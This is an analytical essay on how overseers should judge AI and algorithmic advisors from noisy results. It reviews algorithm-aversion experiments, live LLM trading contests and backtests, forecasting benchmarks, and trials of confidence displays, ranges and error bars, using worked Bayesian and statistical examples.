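One investment result can greatly change how people see an automated advisor. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), about 520 participants rated a robo-advisor (a program that gives investment advice) after a single investment had succeeded or failed. On average, they rated its dependability at 4.91 after a success and 3.42 after a failure. The effect on trust (Cohen's *d* = 1.25) was slightly larger than the effect for the physician in the replication of the bypass case (*d* = 1.10).

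Investors who can't see how a program chose an investment have some reason to think less of the program after a loss, unlike participants in the bypass study. But one result rarely justifies such a large change in opinion.

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) followed people over several days. At first, about 56% adopted the advice of a human advisor and 58% that of an algorithm that gave no explanation. The algorithm's lead grew to 16 percentage points by day 7. The advice failed that day, and adoption of the algorithm fell to 54%, which erased the whole gain.

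For comparison, suppose an investor starts out 50% sure that an advisor is right 60% of the time rather than guessing. Six successes in a row should make the investor 75% sure, and a failure should then lower that only to 70%. Participants may have had good reasons to react more strongly, particularly if the failure was large. However, adoption of the human's advice also returned to about its starting level, so the reaction doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

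### Why people reject the better algorithm

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation of algorithm aversion that doesn't assume people dislike machines. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one.

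This can be written as a penalty that rises more and more slowly as the error grows. The average penalty for a forecaster is

average penalty = sum of [penalty for each error × probability of that error]

Suppose the penalty is the square root of the error. An algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person has a larger average error (5 against 4) but a smaller average penalty (1.58 against 2), so someone who judges forecasts this way will choose the person.

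It also explains why unpredictable fields are a particular problem. With the same penalty, being exactly right is 1.41 better than being off by 2, but being off by 10 is only 0.30 better than being off by 12. An algorithm that is two units more accurate than another therefore has a clear advantage when errors are small and hardly any when they are large.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes how Dietvorst and Bharti gave participants forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty. Participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often when the task was more uncertain. Many recognised that the algorithm was better on average but thought their own predictions were more likely to be exactly right.

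People may also hold algorithms to a standard that no forecaster could meet. Chicago Booth reports another study by Dietvorst in which participants stuck with human forecasts after learning that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal, even though they believed it would do better. In a noisy field, every forecaster misses a demanding goal, so it is more useful to compare the algorithm with whoever would make the forecast instead.

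Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found the same preference in 16 further studies of how people make and judge forecasts. For example, if a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common and an average of 3.2, people tend to predict 5. A statistical model that minimises squared error would predict 3.2, which can never be exactly right.

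Preferring the forecaster with the best chance of being exactly right makes sense when only an exact answer wins a prize, but it is costly in investing, where the largest errors do the most damage. These studies used forecasts of a single number, but the same preference may also mislead people when forecasts are probabilities. If an event has a 60% chance, an AI system that forecasts 60% is never exactly right, while a person who forecasts 100% is exactly right 60% of the time. The AI system still has a much better expected Brier score.

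People seem more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have a little control over its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found this effect even when participants could adjust the forecasts only slightly.

Professional overseers may also override an algorithm to look skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a model in which skilled workers forecast better than an algorithm and unskilled workers forecast worse. The firm would do best if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, but overriding would then be a sign of skill, so unskilled workers would start doing it too. In the model, unskilled workers always override too often, even though they know the algorithm forecasts better than they do. Participants in most experiments have no employer to impress, so the results could understate how often real overseers reject good advice.

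### Believing predictions with no record

People can also find an AI system convincing before it has a track record. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Participants then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI system, from astrology and from a personality test. The researchers had invented all the predictions, which were favourable for half the participants and unfavourable for the other half.

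People generally found the predictions believable. In the researchers' statistical model, the typical validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality test scored about the same as the AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones from the same source, so whether a prediction was favourable affected ratings more than whether it came from AI or astrology.

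Participants who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that belief in AI can resemble superstition, but it may partly reflect that some people give high ratings to almost anything. Participants also had some reason to think an AI system had analysed how they played the game, which a horoscope could not have done. They only rated the predictions and did not have to bet on them. Still, the experiment shows that an AI label can make worthless predictions about someone's finances look credible, and more analytical participants were no less likely to believe them.

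### An overseer at work

Suppose an overseer at an investment firm reviews an AI system that predicts each week whether a currency will rise or fall. The overseer can accept each prediction or replace it with their own, which is right 52% of the time. Before seeing any results, the overseer thinks the system is equally likely to be skilled (right 60% of the time) or guessing (right 50%). The system's expected accuracy is therefore 55%, so the overseer should follow its predictions.

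In the first week the system is wrong, the currency moves sharply, and the firm has its worst loss of the year. The size of the loss is not evidence of the system's skill or lack of it if large moves are as likely to follow a good prediction as a bad one. The miss itself multiplies the odds that the system is skilled by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5), which lowers the probability of skill from 50% to 44%. The expected hit rate falls only to 54.4%, so the overseer should still follow the system.

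The system would have to miss seven times in a row before its expected hit rate fell below the overseer's own 52%. An overseer who takes over after the first week is therefore treating one striking miss like seven ordinary ones. If the system is skilled, the firm will get eight fewer correct predictions in every 100 weeks. The mistake may also be permanent, because a firm that stops recording the system's predictions will never find out how good they were.

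A wrong prediction should count for more if it reveals how the system works. For example, the overseer might find that the system used last year's interest rates. If a skilled system would make this mistake 1% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time, the mistake alone lowers the probability that the system is skilled from 50% to 9%. The overseer should then take over, and would have been right to do so even if the prediction had come true.

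Now suppose the first five predictions are all correct. The odds that the system is skilled rise by a factor of 2.5, so the probability of skill should rise to 71% and the expected hit rate to 57%. In some weeks the overseer has read a central bank announcement that the system hasn't seen, and is then right 65% of the time. The overseer should overrule the system in those weeks, because even a skilled system is right only 60% of the time. If the overseer has concluded from the perfect record that the system is almost never wrong, the overseer will follow the system anyway and can expect about eight fewer correct predictions per 100 such weeks.

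Later results would correct this slowly. If the system is only guessing, an overseer who weighs every result correctly would need about 113 more predictions on average, or more than two years, to lower their estimate of its hit rate to 52%. An overseer who discounts misses, as Leong and Zaki's participants seemed to do, would take longer.

The order of the results should not affect the final estimate of the system's skill. If it has six hits and four misses after ten weeks, the probability that it is skilled is 55%, whether it began with the disaster or with the five hits. But by then the overseer may have stopped using it because of the early disaster, or stopped checking it because of the early hits.

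### Noisy feedback on a language model

No experiment from 2026 appears to have tested how overseers judge a language model from noisy results. Jones and colleagues gave participants either feedback that was certain or none at all, and name this as a limitation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used AI advice to judge from an image whether someone was over 21, but they received no explicit feedback, which the paper leaves to future work. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) comes closer. It examined how people playing games with AI suggestions changed strategy after a good or bad final score. The delay makes it hard to tell which decision was at fault, but that is a different problem from not knowing whether a good decision had an unlucky outcome.

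In *Investor Confidence in Robo Advice*, Birk and Laudi (2024) registered an experiment that would randomly assign investors a human or an algorithm as their advisor, measure what they believed about the advisor's quality, and then see whether they switched. Measuring beliefs would help with part of the question by separating people who misjudge an advisor from people who judge it correctly but dislike using it.

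After a miss, a language model can argue fluently that its forecast was sound and the result unlucky. In a noisy field that argument will often be true, but a model with no skill can make the same one, so people would have difficulty judging skill from it. These investment experiments leave out this difficulty, and Germann and Merkle's algorithm competed only on its returns.

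## What live records of AI traders and forecasters show

Since 2025, several firms have let language models trade in real markets and published the results. An overseer deciding whether to trust such a model would see similar evidence: a few weeks of gains and losses, a ranking, and news reports about which model is winning.

### Seventeen days of Alpha Arena

In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each on October 18, 2025, to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies without human help. The models could borrow to make bets up to 20 times their stake. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that every two or three minutes the models received the same instructions and the same kind of price data, but no news.

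By October 27, DeepSeek had turned its $10,000 into $22,900 and Qwen had gained 108%. Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek and Qwen AI Beat US Rivals In Crypto Trading Contest* reported these figures a week before the contest ended. DeepSeek lost more than half its balance in that last week. The table shows the final returns from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and the balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

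| Model | Final return, Sina | Final return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The sources disagree about fourth place, and by up to 13 points about how much a model lost.

The press treated the result as a national victory, with headlines such as Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. If the six models had finished in random order, the two Chinese models would have taken the top two places one time in 15. That is fairly unlikely, but many other patterns would also have made headlines.

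An essay on the contest, *Zero alpha* (2025), compares the models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the leading model had by late October. But the leader was the best of six models, and among six random traders with independent luck, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did that well. The essay concludes that by the end of the contest, none of the models had done better than random trading.

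That doesn't show that the models lacked skill. Suppose luck typically moves a trader's balance by 10% a day, and skill adds an average of 1% a day, an enormous edge. Ignoring compounding, skill adds 17 points over 17 days, while luck typically moves the result by 41 points (10 × √17) in either direction. This trader would lose money in about one in three such periods.

Nof1 gave a similar warning before the contest ended, writing that "statistical power is limited and early standings can move". It had also seen the rankings change between trial runs.

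The models' habits were more consistent than their rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro traded the most in Nof1's trials, and in the contest it made 238 trades to Qwen's 43. Fees had consumed so much money in early trials that Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. An overseer can see that a model trades too often long before they can judge its skill from its returns.

The models also had to state their confidence in each trade. Qwen usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to performance. Yet Qwen finished first and GPT-5 last, so someone who compared their confidence only with the final ranking could easily conclude that confidence was a sign of skill.

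### A second season with a different winner

Nof1 ran another contest from November 20 to early December 2025, using tokens linked to technology shares. Eight models each traded four $10,000 accounts under different sets of rules. One set required strict limits on losses, and another let the models see their rivals' rankings. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and the accounts lost about a third of their total value, according to Sina.

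Grok 4.20 won this time, gaining 12% across its four accounts. It was a newer version of a model that had lost about half its money in the first season. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* reported that Grok was the only model to end in profit, and suggested that it didn't depend on a single strategy because it had succeeded under several sets of rules. Four good accounts are better evidence than one, but the same model may have made similar bets in all of them.

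Sina also cites Flat Circle's tally of 11 live AI trading contests. The median model made money in only two of them. This suggests losses were common, but it doesn't show that the models predicted prices badly. A model whose predictions are slightly better than chance can still lose money through fees or by betting too much.

### Running the same model again

A live contest happens only once, so nobody can see how the same model might have done with different luck. In a backtest, which replays past markets, researchers can run a model many times. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) analysed 91 such runs of six models. The models traded shares in 56 large US companies over three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. Once a week, each model saw prices, market indicators and recent headlines,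 then chose what to buy and sell. Its orders went through at the next day's opening prices, with trading costs.

Returns from two runs of the same model in the same period, with different random seeds, differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The gap between the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 was only 8.7 points. If returns follow a bell curve, a 5.2-point average difference means each run varies by about 4.6 points around the model's average. It would then take about 83 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between two models. Even so many runs would show only which model did better in that period, because they would all share the same market.

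Wang also separated each return into parts:

return above cash = alpha + sum of (exposure × factor return) + noise

The factors are the overall market and three investment styles: smaller companies, growth companies and recent winners. *Alpha* is the average return left after accounting for these factors, the part that might come from skill at picking shares. The factors accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

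In 2022, a client might have mistaken the models' low exposure to shares for skill at avoiding losses. A fund tracking the S&P 500 index lost 18.6%, while the six models' average results ranged from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 1.4%. But the models had on average only 44% of their money in shares, and a portfolio that is half in cash loses about half as much when the market falls. Low exposure also limited their returns in 2026, when the index fund gained 12.1% and no model averaged more than 8.1%.

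A single run could not have ruled out skill. The standard error of a run's alpha was about 7.2 points a year, so only an alpha of about 14 points or more would have been statistically significant. A manager who really beat the market by 1.5 points a year would almost always have failed this test. The average across all 91 runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models are unlikely to have had a useful edge on average.

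That conclusion applies only to these six models, used in this way. They ranged from a very small open-weight model to mid-size commercial ones, and they couldn't do their own research. The results don't show what the strongest current models could do, or what these models could do with better information.

### Comparing each decision with random ones

A run produces one return but may include hundreds of decisions, so Wang also scored the decisions. For each purchase or sale, the benchmark replaced the chosen company with a random one from the same sector, keeping the same day and direction. It repeated this 1,000 times and checked how the model's average decision ranked among the random versions. A model with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average.

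Suppose a model buys shares in one bank, and they beat the index by 2 percentage points over the next five days. If most other banks' shares did the same, randomly chosen bank shares would do just as well, so the model gets no credit for choosing that bank. Comparing the model's choices with random ones in this way removes much of the luck of trading on a good day or in a sector that happened to rise.

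The 91 runs had an average percentile of 54. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Chance alone would put four or five at each end. Someone shown only the top seven might have thought they had found skilled traders. Across all 9,101 decisions, the models did 0.10 points worse than the index over the next five days, with a 95% range from 0.30 points worse to 0.09 points better.

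This method tests only the choice of company within a sector, so it misses skill or mistakes in deciding how much to invest. In 2020 the models made a costly mistake of this kind. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had put back only 42%.

### Skill or memory

Live trading avoids a problem with backtests, where a model may already have learned from its training data what happened next. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved over various 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

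In a follow-up study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave the same model only a company's stock symbol and the dates, and asked whether its shares would beat the market around an earnings announcement. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training data ended, and 53.3% for later ones. With more than about 110 independent predictions, a 59.2% hit rate would pass the usual test for being better than a coin flip. An overseer who saw only the predictions for earlier announcements could therefore mistake the model's memory for forecasting ability.

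Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that most backtests of LLM investing strategies cover short periods and few stocks, which makes the strategies look better than they are.

### Thousands of agents at once

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger live samples from two groups of AI trading agents that the researchers' own laboratory had built. In the first group, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and a Qwen model traded 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, and 16% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so even an agent with some skill could have lost money.

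The second group included 500 to 599 agents over its whole history and traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The humans came from a leaderboard, so they may have been better than average. The simulation also left out some real trading costs, which probably made the agents look better than they were.

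Thousands of accounts provide less evidence than their number suggests because their trades aren't independent. At one point, 1,544 of the first group's agents bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade in the second group as independent made the uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. By that measure, 6,400 trades provided about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones.

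Neither group showed any skill at predicting prices. Agents that had done well were not detectably more likely than others to do well later. In the larger of two tests, the correlation between earlier and later results was 0.07. Its p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.02 to 0.16, so some agents may have been slightly better than others, but past results would have been little help in choosing them.

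Bad habits were much easier to see in the large sample. The second group's agents typically borrowed to bet five times their stake, whether prices were calm or extremely volatile. Fast-trading agents that followed recent price trends held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures, which happen when losses use up the money behind a bet.

Even with this much data, Barton and colleagues mistook noise for skill, and they retracted three of their earlier results. One was an apparent edge from delayed prices, which was caused by an error in the recorded times. In each of the other two, they claimed to have found the only profitable group of agents, but the finding failed when they checked which days the groups had traded on. In a separate test, agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, so a smaller gap between two versions of an agent could easily be chance.

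Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded market situations to three leading models in June 2026, including Claude Fable 5, and found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions. When forced to choose a trade, Claude changed its choice on repeated attempts in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. An overseer might take Claude's consistency as a sign of skill, but its choices were not clearly better. The situations came from only seven days, so the test could have missed a real difference between the models.

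### When the seller keeps the record

Companies that sell trading agents also publish records. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report on four agents run by their own firm, Hygentra. The agents made 2,627 trades in six and a half months, 82% of them simulated, and gained an average of 0.05% per trade after fees.

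The best agent gained 0.84% per trade over 178 trades. Its average wins and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.35 points, which puts the result at most 2.4 standard errors above zero. A result that far above zero would usually count as significant, but if the uncertainty is 2.5 times larger, as it was for Barton and colleagues' agents, the result is only about one standard error above zero. The agent was also the best of four, and 76% of its trades were bets on falling prices, in a period that included a 29% market decline. Naja and colleagues say the results don't prove a lasting edge.

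Firms may also hide their successes. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* describes public results to date as indistinguishable from random. As its title suggests, anyone with a working system has good reason to keep it private, because competitors could copy it. The lack of convincing public records is therefore weak evidence that no AI system can trade well.

### Forecasting records

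Forecasting can reveal skill sooner than trading, because a model can answer hundreds of separate questions in a short time and its score doesn't depend on how much it bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Prediction Arena, a 57-day experiment in which six leading models traded real money on prediction markets. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. This large difference suggests that the returns depended on much more than the models' ability to forecast.

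ForecastBench scores forecasts directly. In 2024, the best models had a Brier score of about 0.136, where lower is better, or 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.096. Without the crowd's forecast, the models were therefore about 0.04 behind the superforecasters. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size requires about 160 independent questions.

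These scores are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, so they don't show how well current models forecast. AI results can go out of date quickly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not clearly beat a forecaster who always said 50%, and a 2024 study in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. The 2024 result doesn't prove the models were as good as the crowd.

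An overseer can also learn why a model scored well or badly by splitting its Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The two calibrated advisors described earlier differed only in resolution. The one who could tell 90% events from 60% events had a resolution of 0.0225, and the one who always said 75% had a resolution of zero. A model with good resolution but poor calibration may still be useful, because an overseer with enough past forecasts can adjust its probabilities.

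Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, Foresight Arena, uses this method, but its comparisons between AI agents are best treated as simulated. According to the paper's abstract, they come from a simulation based on published scores, with live results to follow, but the introduction describes a live evaluation of five models. The estimate that it takes about 350 predictions to detect a 0.02 edge is a calculation that doesn't depend on the simulation or the live evaluation.

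Foresight Arena also makes it hard to alter a forecast after the event. Each agent submits a coded version of its forecasts before the deadline and reveals the originals later, so everyone can check that they match. But anyone can register an agent, so a developer could presumably enter many and advertise only the best, as a fund company can with its funds.

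## Trials of interfaces and review procedures

A firm can change what an overseer sees of an AI system's advice and when the overseer has to judge it, even though it can't make markets less noisy. Many trials of such changes measure trust or reliance, but more of either isn't always better. Trust is better placed only if the overseer follows the system more when its advice beats their own judgment and less when it doesn't. A display that made every system look trustworthy would help people overseeing good systems, but it would also lead others to follow bad advice.

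### Ranges instead of single figures

A range shows people how much results vary, so a disappointing day is less likely to look like a broken promise. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested ranges with 51 gig drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. A scheduling tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated the earnings based on what drivers in the same city had earned at those hours.

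The drivers' real earnings were noisy. They reported earning about as much as the tool estimated on 49% of their days with it, more on 23% and less on 28%.

Each driver saw one of four displays. The ranges ran from a pessimistic figure (the 10th percentile of past earnings) to an optimistic one (the 90th), with the average in between. The hedged version also said the estimate was what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average. Trust is measured on a five-point scale, and reliance is the estimated chance that a driver would use the tool at least as much the next day. The figures for reliance and later trust come from statistical models that adjust for how earnings compared with the estimates.

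| Display | Trust before use | Reliance during the trial | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Weekly average with range | 4.18 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Weekly average with range, hedged | 3.37 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

Ranges raised trust before the drivers had earned anything, so the increase can't have come from seeing that the tool was accurate. The increase had disappeared by the end of the trial. Daily averages and hedged ranges raised reliance without raising trust. Those differences were only just statistically significant, with about 13 drivers per display. The measure of reliance also counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as having cut back. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the trial.

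Interviews suggest some drivers misread the ranges. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen the ranges, three said they paid attention to the optimistic figure over the average, at least to some extent. One lost trust in the tool partly because the pessimistic figures seemed too low. But a driver should beat a 10th-percentile figure nine times out of ten, so an accurate figure will usually look too low. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said their first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the trial.

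The trial measured trust and reliance but not whether ranges helped drivers choose better hours, so it is evidence that a range can change trust, but not that it makes trust better justified.

### Confidence scores

A score on each piece of advice could help an overseer more than a general impression of the system, because it could show which advice to follow. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI system's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the puzzles.

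The labels were helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. They were misleading on seven, where this was reversed, and showed medium confidence on the remaining five. Advice with helpful labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 for advice with misleading labels. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

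Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels well calibrated, but the labels also separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't require. A system that gets 60% of its currency forecasts right is perfectly calibrated if it gives each one a 60% chance of being right. It can't label the correct forecasts "high" and the incorrect ones "low", because nobody knows in advance which will be correct. The 20-point gain shows the value of knowing which answers are right, and no system can provide that in a noisy field.

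Participants also seemed to value confidence more than calibration. Their average usefulness ratings, out of 4, were 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice, compared with 2.21 for helpful labels and 2.09 for misleading ones.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, used percentages instead of labels. In each of two experiments, 126 people guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a system that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice photographs. The table shows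 how much the advice improved accuracy on 30 further photographs.

| Average stated confidence | Noticed the mismatch, no help | Noticed the mismatch, with help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

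The warning helped people notice the system's overconfidence but didn't clearly improve their answers. Those who learned that the system was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice. They also trusted its predictions less, seemingly because they took "overconfident" to mean "inaccurate", although it was still right 70% of the time.

None of these outcomes was noisy, since each puzzle had a right answer and each photograph came from one city.

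If developers corrected the confidence score before anyone saw it, users would not need a warning. Li and colleagues consider better-calibrated scores the real solution, and in both experiments the well-calibrated system helped people most. But to correct a score, developers need to know how often the system was right. By the statistical standard used earlier, they would need about 137 independent results to detect that a system with a stated confidence of 80% is right only 70% of the time. They would need about 760 if the stated confidence is 60% and the system is right 55% of the time, which is more typical of a noisy field. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems.

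### Error bars

Even an accurate display of uncertainty can mislead people if it shows uncertainty about the wrong quantity. A confidence interval shows how precisely someone has measured an average, while a prediction interval shows how much individual results vary around it.

Suppose an AI system has made 400 independent trades that beat the index by an average of 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0 to 2 points, while the 95% prediction interval for a single trade runs from about −19 to 21. A chart of the confidence interval makes the system look as if it almost always beats the index, but if returns follow a bell curve, a single trade does so only about 54% of the time. More trades would narrow the confidence interval further, but the next trade would be just as hard to predict.

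*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports that people who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and would pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, changing the scale of the chart reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animations that showed one possible result after another worked better. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) reports three experiments in which even experts took a precise estimate to mean that results were predictable.

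Marking the average on a chart may also distract people from the spread. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without the average. Adding the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions.

The outcomes in these experiments varied a lot, as they do in noisy fields, but participants read charts of effects and did not judge an advisor from a series of results. The experiments suggest that an overseer should see how much single results vary. They don't show that a chart of this variation would stop the overseer from overreacting to the next loss.

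### Adjusting a track record

Most displays of a track record give the raw hit rate, which exaggerates what a short record can show. An alternative is to combine the record with what is known about advisors in general. If most advisors in a field are close to 50%, the display could treat each new advisor as if they already had 100 results, half of them hits:

adjusted hit rate = (hits + 50) ÷ (predictions + 100)

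An advisor with 14 hits in 20 predictions has a raw hit rate of 70% but an adjusted hit rate of 53% (64 ÷ 120).

| Record | Raw hit rate | Adjusted hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hits out of 20 | 70% | 53% |
| 110 hits out of 200 | 55% | 53% |
| 140 hits out of 200 | 70% | 63% |
| 700 hits out of 1,000 | 70% | 68% |

The first two advisors have very different raw hit rates, but the best estimate of their skill is the same. The adjustment matters less as a record grows, so the estimate for an advisor who really is right 70% of the time will eventually approach 70%.

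The 100 imaginary results are a prior, meaning what is believed before seeing the record. Using 100 assumes that true hit rates typically differ from 50% by about five points. A firm could estimate the right prior from the records of every advisor in the field, including those who gave up. Too strong a prior makes skilled advisors look closer to average than they are, while too weak a prior leaves too much luck in the estimate, and a seller would have a reason to choose a weak one. With a prior worth only 10 results, the same 14 hits in 20 would give an estimate of 63%.

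No trial appears to have tested this proposal by giving overseers a record adjusted in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Leong and Zaki's experiments with a fictitious share, which had noisy outcomes. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they argue that confirmation bias led people to systematically overrate advisors only because their initial expectations were too high. An adjusted record would lower those initial expectations.

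A summary can also mislead, as the star ratings did. Telling people how lucky predictions arose had uncertain effects in the coin-flip experiments. A display could add a comparison with random choices, like the one Wang used for AI traders, but overseers might ignore that too. Someone who has just watched an advisor get 14 out of 20 right may not believe a figure of 53%.

### Feedback on the overseer's own judgment

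Whether an overseer should follow an advisor depends on the accuracy of both. An overseer who is right 52% of the time but feels 70% sure will reject advice from a system that is right 60% of the time, even if they estimate the system's accuracy correctly.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested several ways to correct this kind of overconfidence. Participants predicted whether prospective jurors thought terminally ill patients should have the right to end their lives. The jurors were real people who had answered a US survey, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and how often they attended religious services. Outcomes were noisy because people with the same age and habits can disagree. Participants could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation that used the same facts and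 was right about 74% of the time on new cases.

The first experiment, with 114 students, tested ordinary feedback. Some students learned the right answer after each of 120 practice cases, and everyone then judged 60 more without feedback. Students with the button used it in fewer than half of the cases. They were right 65% of the time and felt about 76% sure, whether or not they had received feedback. Afterwards, they estimated how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. The average guess was 49% among those who had received feedback and 61% among the rest, but the true figure was about 25%.

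Sieck and Arkes discuss one reason feedback may not help in a noisy task. People tend to change their method after a wrong prediction, so they may abandon even the best method, because it is often wrong too.

The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, added bar charts comparing each person's accuracy with their average confidence, but the charts had no detectable effect. After every 40 practice cases, some participants were asked whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Those participants later looked at the equation in 39% to 48% of cases, compared with 26% to 29% for the others, but remained just as overconfident.

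Feedback finally reduced overconfidence in the third experiment, where it required students to work with the numbers. After 75 students judged 60 practice cases, about half of them saw a chart of their results and had to enter from memory their accuracy, their average confidence, and how far they should adjust it. In the test that followed, these students looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the others. They were right 68% of the time instead of 64%, and their overconfidence was 6 points instead of 10.

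This study provides better evidence than most trials of interfaces, because the outcomes were noisy and people's decisions improved. But participants learned only about themselves from the feedback, not about the equation. The feedback helped because they had been relying on the equation too little, and it might equally have pushed people towards a bad advisor. An overseer could answer similar questions about an AI system's accuracy and stated confidence, but that version is untested.

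Noise also limits what this kind of feedback can reveal. A hit rate based on 60 cases has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it can reveal overconfidence of 20 points in an overseer but not 5. At one prediction a week, collecting 60 cases takes more than a year.

### Judging advice before the result

If an overseer writes an assessment before seeing the result, the result can't affect it. The overseer might record what information the system used, whether its reasons support its forecast, how likely the system is to be skilled, and how much a hit or a miss should change that opinion. In the earlier currency example, a note that one miss should barely change the system's expected hit rate would have been a reason not to abandon the system after the first week's loss.

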